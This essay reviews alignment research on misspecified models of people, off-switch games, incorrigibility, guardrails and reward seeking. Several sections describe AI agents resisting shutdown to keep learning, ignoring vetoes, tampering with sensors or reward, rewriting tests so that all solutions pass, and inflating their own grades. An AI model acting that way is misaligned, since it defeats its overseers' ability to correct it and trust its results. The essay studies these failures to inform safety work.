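No model of people will be exactly right, so designers need to know which errors are harmless. Inverse reinforcement learning generally assumes that people choose the best option every time, choose better options more often, or behave as randomly as they can while still doing well. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes a mathematical framework that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the kinds of error each of these three models can tolerate.

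The kind of error in the model matters. Suppose, for example, that people follow the standard formula for noisy choice, under which they make more mistakes when options are close in value. If the learner misjudges only the amount of noise, it gets every difference in value wrong by the same factor but still ranks the options correctly.

Now suppose the learner misjudges how much people care about the future. A treat available today is worth 10, and a different treat available next year is worth 12. The person counts next year's pleasures at half their value, so they act as if today's treat were better by 10 − 6 = 4. The learner has the right noise level and the right value for today's treat, but it assumes that people count next year's pleasures at 90% of their value. To explain the same choices, it must give next year's treat a value v such that 10 − 0.9v = 4, so v is about 6.7. If it can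 later provide either treat immediately, it will provide the one worth 10 instead of the one worth 12.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, went on to examine how large the error in the inferred reward can become, and concluded that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can make it very large. This result does not show how often real human behaviour differs from the models in ways that cause such large errors.

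### Mistaking means for ends

One such error occurs in the standard method for learning rewards from comparisons. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that common methods can't tell these cases apart.

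The standard method assumes that when people compare two short pieces of behaviour, they add up the reward in each. But people also consider where each piece is leading. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people count the reward so far plus the value of the final state, meaning how well things are likely to go from there. They prove that if the comparisons are between single steps and link all the states together, a learner with unlimited data will mistake the value of each state for the reward. The inferred function predicts people's choices perfectly, so further comparisons of this kind would not expose the mistake.

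An environment with three states illustrates the damage. An agent in the ordinary state can try to reach an intermediate state, which carries a reward of −1, and from there it can move to the goal, which carries a reward of M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

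Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1%. The best policy is to keep heading for the goal, which earns about 0.97 a step on average. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent there. Under the learned reward, heading for the goal earns about 1.03 a step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. In this example, the same thing happens whenever the learned reward for the intermediate state is above about 1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

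The theorem applies only to this small environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the best states but can easily linger in promising but unrewarding ones. They also point to a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped on the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward treated being close to the key as an achievement.

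Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then for longer. An AI system that learned its reward from comparing transcripts of good sessions might value each minute of resistance for its own sake. A cured patient stops coming, so the system would earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the same flaw could reappear with another intermediate step.

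The damage from a wrong model of the human depends on what people express in their feedback. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work on feedback in which people report how good an action is compared with the best one available. A learner that mistakes this for reward will still choose the right actions if it learns the comparison exactly, but the approximations used in the experiments led to poor results.

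### People who are still learning

Standard methods also assume that a person's behaviour follows the same pattern over time, although people often improve with practice or discover what they like. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested what happens when this assumption is false. The simulated person moved around a grid of 25 squares and had one of 25 possible reward functions, so the observer started by giving each a 4% probability. The person was learning by trial and error, but the observer assumed that they already knew what they were doing. After 181 demonstrations, the probability the observer gave to the true reward function was barely above 4%.

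Early demonstrations misled the observer most. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people get used to a task before collecting data from them.

An observer that allowed for learning did much better, even when it was wrong about the details. Giles and Chan varied a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how the person learned from delayed rewards. When the true setting was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for any assumed setting from 0 to 0.8. This suggests that designers may only have to get the general form of the model right. But the people were simulated, and they followed learning rules from the same family that the observer used.

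People who are still learning can even reveal more about their preferences than experts do. In one example, a person has two buttons, and each produces an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know it will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and switch after getting the other, which reveals their preference.

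In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved what an observer can infer about a person who is still learning, under two assumptions about how that person learns. The weaker assumption is only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which choice is best by guessing that it is whatever the person did last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option. For example, if someone tries many kinds of film and settles on thrillers, an observer can tell that thrillers are their favourite, but not whether comedies are a close second. An assistant that has to trade thrillers against something else needs to know how much more the person likes them.

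Under the stronger assumption, the person gets better at estimating the rewards but still chooses with a fixed amount of randomness. The observer can then learn how comedies compare from the person's occasional choice of one. If it knows how random the choices are, it can recover the values of all the options, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each. So what the observer can learn depends on an assumption about the person's mistakes that it has to supply itself.

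### Building human error into the model

A model that allows only for random mistakes will infer the wrong preferences from a person who makes the same mistake repeatedly. If someone vows every morning to give up smoking and buys cigarettes every evening, the model will soon infer that they want to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds false beliefs and systematic inconsistency into the model, so that it can infer these along with the preferences. Human volunteers in the study, given the same observations, also explained the choices by systematic departures from the best behaviour. This supports the idea that people share assumptions about one another's mistakes, and that designers can write some of them down.

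On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah said that specifying every human bias seemed difficult because people are biased in many ways, and he described an attempt to have a neural network learn the biases instead. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method of this kind, which they call a promising first try. It starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adapts it to fit a person's behaviour. This starting point is a mild bridging assumption, since it makes the method more likely to find a roughly rational planner than one that always chooses the worst option.

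Some situations also reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. If the doctor treats whenever the chance of illness is above 20%, they must regard a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, an observer could not infer this trade-off from the doctor's decisions.

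The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make such preferences easier to identify, and that an observer can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the observer, while able to allow for a good deal of human error, already assumes that the decisions express a trade-off between two kinds of mistake.

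## Whether remaining doubt keeps the agent from acting on a wrong hypothesis

An agent that has misread people does less harm if it is unsure enough to let them stop it. Shah relied on this when he suggested that people might correct a learner's mistakes as they came up. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would accept such a correction.

### The value of a veto

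A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or switches it off.

A rational human lets the robot proceed only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and

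E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without consulting the human. Waiting is never worse than this, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +5 and a 40% chance to it being worth −5. Acting is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, because the human will stop the action if it is bad.

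The advantage disappears if the robot already knows U, and it can reverse if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows its task and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot's confidence that the action is good is p, acting is worth 5 × (2p − 1) and waiting is worth 5 × (p − ε). The robot prefers to act once p is greater than 1 − ε, which means once it is more confident in the action than in the human's judgement. For a human who errs 5% of the time, the values are:

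| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| 95% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 99% | 4.90 | 4.70 |

At 99% confidence, the robot overrides the human even if that confidence is misplaced. If the action had only a 60% chance of being good, overriding the human would be worth 1, while deferring would be worth 2.75. The learner that took a drugged person's answers at face value reached odds of about 43,700 to 1 in favour of a falsehood. With stakes like these, it would ignore a veto from anyone it thought was wrong more than once in about 43,700 decisions.

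Making the robot less confident can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy report of what a customer wants, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the human first sends the robot information about their preferences, and proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone.

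A correction must also provide enough evidence to change the robot's belief. The block-building robot kept working on the wrong shape because the person's most informative move fitted both shapes. Lazarski and Fisac show that the evidence from a correct move is limited in this way whenever every best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal. If the true goal has k best actions and the other has m, a single correct move can multiply the odds of the true goal by at most about m/k. In the block task, this limit is 2.

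### Doubt about the wrong thing

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that designers may make a mistake in a part of the program that the robot does not doubt. In Carey's example, the human knows whether a number θ is 0 or 1, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed the wrong sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

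By the faulty formula, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it beats the safe action whatever θ is. The robot can learn only about θ from the human's orders, so no order can change what it does. It ignores even an order to shut down, because shutting down is worth only 0. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but that gives it no reason to obey. In 5% of cases, the formula is faulty and θ is 1. The human then loses 50, which lowers their average result by 2.5. Since they can never gain more than 2, their expected result is a loss whatever orders they give.

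One reply is to make the robot doubt the formula too. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 10% probability to the correct formula and expected the human to give a wrong order once in 200 times. An order to take the safe action would be very unlikely under the faulty formula but normal under the correct one with θ equal to 1. The robot's belief in the correct formula would rise to about 92%, and it would obey. Carey answers that a robot protected in this way against every possible error would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will use approximations, which can contain their own mistakes.

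Carey also considered hard-wiring the off switch. The human can then order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, it will take that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it exactly what it would lose by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would make it do so.

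Another safeguard has the robot obey for a trial period and act independently only if it has predicted the human's orders well. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still do harm. It mistakes two different actions for a single action, so during the trial it appears to predict the human perfectly. But when it chooses that action itself, it always performs the worse of the two.

These examples are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about what the human values, but they show how much has to go right before the theorem applies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts Carey's point that a system can resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Carey prefers to add a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify rigorously, that can override everything else,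 and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. Carey thought designers could probably build this into an assistance game.

### Fully updated deference

A robot may also stop deferring because it expects to learn more later. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response to Russell's research centre from MIRI, the institute associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is unsure which colour that is but has no doubt that people want the paperclips.

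In Arbital's example, an agent considers three possible goals equally likely and starts to pursue the first. It sees its programmers approaching the off switch, concludes that the first goal was wrong, and gives each of the other two a probability of one half. Suppose the agent could achieve 10 if it knew the right goal, people could achieve 6 without the agent, and the best compromise between the two remaining goals is worth 4. Shutting down is then better than pursuing the compromise.

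But the agent can also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If it is sure this will work, the plan is worth 10, so it resists. If a wrong conclusion is worth 0, the agent resists as long as it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of identifying the right goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the first example above, perfect independent research would be worth 3, the same as waiting for a perfect human. Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time would be worth 0.25 less, so the robot would prefer research if doing it reduced the payoff by less than 0.25.

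Designers can't easily solve this by making the doubt permanent. If the agent thinks human behaviour carries no information about its goal, it has no reason to defer to people. If some doubt remains after it has collected all the evidence it can, it will maximise the probability-weighted average of the remaining goals, as if that average were a fixed goal. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist correction from the start, including attempts to change its learning rule.

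Some defenders of assistance games reply that nobody should expect a good reasoner to defer forever. If the agent's prior and model of people are sound, it will eventually understand what people want at least as well as they can explain it, and it should then treat their orders as one source of evidence among many. Arbital accepts that designers who had such a prior could tell the agent to learn and improve itself. But critics object that deference was supposed to protect people if the prior was wrong. This objection succeeds, at least for an agent capable enough to resist correction until it has finished learning. For a less capable agent, a human veto can remain the best source of information for a long time.

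### Choosing at random among good options

All these agents choose the action that looks best given their beliefs, so a serious mistake in those beliefs can lead directly to a bad action. An alternative is quantilisation, which chooses at random among options that look good. This method did best in the corrupt-reward experiments. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The motivating example is a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash.

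Everitt and colleagues applied this idea to their model of corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose there are N states, of which at most q are corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least (1 − δ) × N states reach the threshold. The probability of picking a corrupt state is then at most q / ((1 − δ)N), so the agent's expected true reward is at least

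δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

A higher threshold excludes mediocre states but makes the corrupt ones a larger share of those that remain. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the average regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

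The Bayesian agent that used rewards only as evidence could have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. Randomness helps because corrupt states are often the ones that a maximiser prefers, like the house robot's shower. If states were corrupted at random, choosing at random would not help. What the agent randomises over also matters. If a hundred actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a robot that picks actions at random will usually end up in the shower, while one that picks between the two places at random has an even chance of avoiding it.

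A quantiliser's guarantee requires errors to be rare among the options that look good, so it offers little protection if a wrong model of people overrates most of those options. The quantiliser also gives up some reward even when nothing is corrupt. The simple version assumes that the agent can reach and stay in any state. The general version has to estimate the value of every possible fixed policy, which Everitt and colleagues consider unsuitable for practical use.

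In Taylor's framework, the agent can choose randomly from the actions of a trusted demonstrator. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is best if some fairly common actions do much better than ordinary imitation. Otherwise, it is usually best to just imitate the demonstrator.

### Staying close to a trusted person

Developers of language models use a related safeguard. They start with a base model trained to predict what people write, then train it to earn reward while penalising its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. This divergence is infinite if the trained model gives any probability to something the base model would never do.

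In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show why this can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1% because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. A trained agent that matches the imitation also takes the action 0.1% of the time, so its divergence is zero from the imitation but infinite from the person. Training the imitation well keeps the person's behaviour likely under the imitation, but doesn't ensure that the person might do everything the imitation makes likely.

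The danger is greatest in new situations, where the imitation must allow for many possible behaviours. As the earlier construction showed, one of its hypotheses is that the person will switch to maximising reward after some event that has not yet happened. An agent can wait for such an event and then start maximising reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence from the imitation this requires is limited by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the goal and a few other details. The limit doesn't depend directly on how long the agent keeps this up, because after the switch the imitation predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

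They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model. The base model played a student, and a trained agent built on the same model played a teacher. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each agent had a limit of 10 or 20 nats on its total divergence from the base model over a conversation. A nat is a unit of information, like the bit, and 10 nats is enough for an agent to always produce a behaviour that the base model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations.

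The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agents used most of their budget to start this pattern and very little to continue it. Agents with the larger budget also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model's to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

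Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agents stayed within their divergence budget relative to the base model but exceeded it relative to the people the model imitated. Lengthening the conversation without increasing the budget did not make the silences less frequent, and with the larger budget they became more frequent. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per word is small.

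The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitation towards simple behaviour. It doesn't test whether the best ways to gain reward are simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. Mixtral is also not an exact Bayesian, and none of the agents did anything like seizing control of its reward.

### Requiring agreement among plausible hypotheses

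Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their proposal uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed in earlier work. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the trusted person from most to least probable. It keeps each hypothesis whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it.

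Suppose two hypotheses remain. One predicts that the person will take action A with probability 90% and action B with probability 10%, while the other predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator takes A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%, and it asks the person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If any remaining hypothesis rules out an action, the imitator never takes it.

This is safe as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, so if α is smaller than δ times that prior, the true hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, so any agent that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the person.

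The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to have some prior probability, and the designers must choose α without knowing that probability. A smaller α is safer but keeps more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. The probability of asking falls over time, since the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite, but it could fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also say that nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently, and that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

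### Blocking actions that might be harmful

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a guardrail, a separate system that rejects an agent's action if it is too likely to cause harm. They compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. It is safer to use the highest estimate of harm from any member, as long as the committee excludes members whose theories the evidence has made implausible.

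Suppose there are four theories and α is 0.05:

| Posterior of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts | Does it remain on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 20% | 1% | Yes |
| 8% | 30% | Yes |
| 2% | 90% | No |

The average estimate of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 4.5%. A guardrail that used this average and rejected anything above 5% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate on the list, 30%, and rejects the action. If the true theory is on the list, the real chance of harm can't be higher than that estimate.

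Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails on a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions to earn reward, but the game "explodes" and ends if a single reward is too high. There are 1,024 possible settings for the rewards, all equally likely at first, so a guarantee that holds with 95% probability needs an α below about 0.00005. Guardrails with very small values of α rejected almost every action, so few games exploded but the agents earned little. The guarantee can therefore greatly reduce an agent's reward in practice. With α close to 1, the guardrails rejected few actions and many games exploded. Intermediate values performed about as well as the average estimate used in ordinary Bayesian prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

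A low limit on the risk of each action also does not keep the total risk low. With a 10% limit, even a guardrail that used the true chance of harm allowed frequent explosions. If every action had a 10% chance of ending the game, about 93% of games would end that way within the agent's 25 turns.

Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that correspond to the world and channel hypotheses. One predicts actual harm, and the other predicts whether a sensor will record harm. Neither can displace the other while the sensor works, so for a small enough α, both are very likely to remain on the list until the sensor first fails. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt without having to decide which theory is right.

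If somebody tampers with the sensor, later readings will tend to favour the theory about recorded harm, so the protection depends on preventing the first attempt. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to define harm, calculate the posteriors efficiently, and prevent an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that only approximates them. The guarantee also fails if none of the theories is correct, since the remaining theories might all underestimate the harm.

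### Pessimism about anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that usually maximises expected reward but has a pessimistic prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments where the reward can fall to a large negative number, −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent assigns a low probability to such a fall in familiar situations. In a new situation, it can't rule out the fall and has little to gain from taking the risk. If the expected value of its best plan is −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

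If p is the probability that rewards will be −L from now on, the agent's expected average reward is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p. If L is 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to make the agent call in the mentor.

With a 10% belief in the channel hypothesis and 1,000 steps left, the agent that could hold a card in front of its camera expected to gain about 9.2 from a one-step trial. Suppose it now also sees a 0.1% chance that covering the camera for the first time will reduce its reward to −100 on every remaining step. That possibility lowers the trial's expected total reward by about 100, so the trial is no longer worthwhile, even though the agent has not rejected the channel hypothesis.

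Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning will never cause a given event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it before. If the mentors never cause a catastrophe of this kind, neither will the agent. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the value of L that the guarantee requires. A larger L makes the agent more cautious and raises the limit on how often it may have to hand over control.

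The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn, but less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step, provided the prior gives the true environment some weight. An earlier design by Cohen and Hutter achieved similar goals but was more complicated and did not guarantee how fast the agent would learn.

The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may refuse to do something beneficial just because no mentor has done it. The ideal version is also impossible to compute. And the agent might build a successor without its pessimistic prior, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

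## Whether trained AI systems learn goals in this way

An ideal Bayesian agent has a prior, a likelihood and a planning rule because its designers wrote them down. A language model has no such parts. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside its neural network, so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely. One of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ after each output by

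Δθ = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the network's probability of producing output y given input x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. r is the reward, b is the average of recent rewards, and η sets the step size. Outputs that score above average become more likely, and those that score below average become less likely. The reward enters the update only as a multiplier, so the network doesn't have to observe it, predict it or hold any belief about what it indicates.

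### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argues that reward need not become an agent's goal. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation came just before it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the press strengthens the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a decision to act for the sake of a button press. If it has come to care about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy.

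Turner argues that people debating wireheading wrongly treat reward maximisation as part of the definition of reinforcement learning. Some theorems show that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume far more exploration than is realistic, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If an agent has never seized control of its reward, training has not reinforced that behaviour. Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that training pushes real systems to do the same.

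Turner argues that selecting for high reward favors agents that pursue reward no more than agents that pursue something that always accompanied it in training. If the goal was the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. This shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but it could still be likely. Cohen's argument starts from the same ambiguity, but Cohen expects a capable agent to test what the reward depends on, while Turner expects the agent to avoid the test because of goals it has already formed.

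Turner has since withdrawn one part of the argument. In 2022, Turner thought that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, before the system had learned that rewards existed. But a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning starts, so it can already reason about reward, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

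Others reject more of the argument. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern for the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One argument for this view is that even the simple training methods Turner's essay covers can produce a more sophisticated learner inside the network that predicts reward and plans to get it. Cohen's agent, which must work out the aim of each new video game, would need something like this inner learner. So the type of training method doesn't determine which goals the trained system has.

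### Agents that learn mostly from experience

The danger may be greater for a type of agent that Steven Byrnes (2025) considers in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton had proposed agents that learn mainly from their own experience instead of human text. In their plan, a neural network computes the reward from measurements of the world. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust how the network combines the measurements.

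Byrnes objects that the agent could earn more by forcing the user to exercise on pain of death, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. The satisfaction reports don't solve this, because the agent could also force people to report that they are satisfied, or alter them so that they do. Byrnes compares the adjustable reward to a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which every setting is dangerous, so choosing one carefully doesn't help. The plan measures success by the feedback itself and doesn't treat a report of satisfaction as evidence that could be false. Measuring success this way is one of the conditions under which Everitt and colleagues found that an agent may have a motive to influence its feedback.

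Byrnes allows that an agent may not pursue exactly what its reward function measures. The agent chooses plans with a learned value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. Training brings these estimates closer to the real rewards, but the two can still differ in situations the agent hasn't met. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people who are addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function. An agent could likewise leave its reward button alone, as Turner expects, or tamper with its reward to protect a goal that nobody intended, so tampering alone would not show whether the agent wanted reward.

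On this account, today's language models are a poor guide to such agents. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to continue human text, so it picks up human behaviour directly. An agent that learns from experience and sees a man queueing learns only that people who queue get ice cream. It doesn't become inclined to queue, or to be considerate to others in the queue. Byrnes therefore takes kindness in a present language model as some evidence of good tendencies, but would expect kindness in an agent that learns from experience to be faked unless somebody invents a better reward function.

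Byrnes expects developers to keep correcting the failures they can see until agents can anticipate the corrections and plan around them. Nobody had built such agents when the post appeared, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about their design. Experiments on language models can test the narrower question of what reinforcement learning adds to a network already trained on human text.

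### How to tell a habit from a goal

A model can get a high score in the wrong way for several reasons. Training may have strengthened a habit, the model may aim to satisfy whatever assigns the score (the grader), or it may have learned the wrong goal from honest feedback. These explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

| What training has produced | The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | The model could raise its score without doing the task |
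|---|---|---|
| A habit that used to score well | It behaves as before | It ignores the chance unless the situation resembles training |
| A goal of pleasing the grader | It behaves as the grader now prefers | It takes the chance |
| A mistaken goal in the world | It behaves as before | It ignores the chance unless a high score serves the goal |

To distinguish a habit from a mistaken goal, a researcher can block the model's usual route to an outcome and see whether it looks for another. But a model that pleases its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining, will still look like one that values approval for its own sake as long as it believes the grader has power over it.

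The usual terms don't clearly separate these cases. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use "reward hacking" both for training that reinforces bad behaviour because the reward was badly chosen and for a model that cheats on a task described in its prompt. Turner instead distinguishes seeking the reward signal itself from finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. A commenter on Turner's follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, suggested drawing the chain of causes that leads to the reward and asking where the model intervenes in it.

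*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning setup in which a language model writes code and can also edit the program that tests it. The model rewrites the test to print a message instead of checking the answer, so every solution passes. This gives the model control of the feedback channel, but the update rule would strengthen the edit just as it strengthens good code, whether or not the model was aiming at reward. If the researchers moved the test and the model went looking for it, that would show it was aiming at reward.

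Turner cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards changing its own reward function. The model changed it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against the model having a strong motive to change its reward, although the files it could change did not affect its actual training.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave models direct control of their reward signal. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade became its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure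 of accuracy. In the control condition, the model did not grade itself. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

When the Llama model's own grades set its reward, its reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. Some of the rest may arise because Africa and Ting scored summaries by their overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score poorly.

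They prove that an optimal agent in this position would always inflate its grades. If honest work earns a reward of at most r per step, the agent gets at least 1 − r more per step by giving itself full marks. But the models could learn the same behaviour without working this out. Suppose the recent average reward is 0.7. A poor summary with a grade of 1 produces an update of +0.3, which makes both the summary and the grade more likely. A good summary with a grade of 0.5 produces an update of −0.2. The update doesn't depend on the quality of the summary, so training favours high grades and does nothing to keep the summaries accurate.

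The experiment therefore shows what happens when designers connect a signal to what it should measure. It doesn't show a motive to control feedback, and it can't show a mistaken goal learned from honest feedback, because the rewarded feedback was never tied to the truth. A follow-up could convince the trained model that only accurate grades now earn reward. If its grades fell before further training, that would suggest it had been aiming at reward, but habit would be the simpler explanation if they stayed high.

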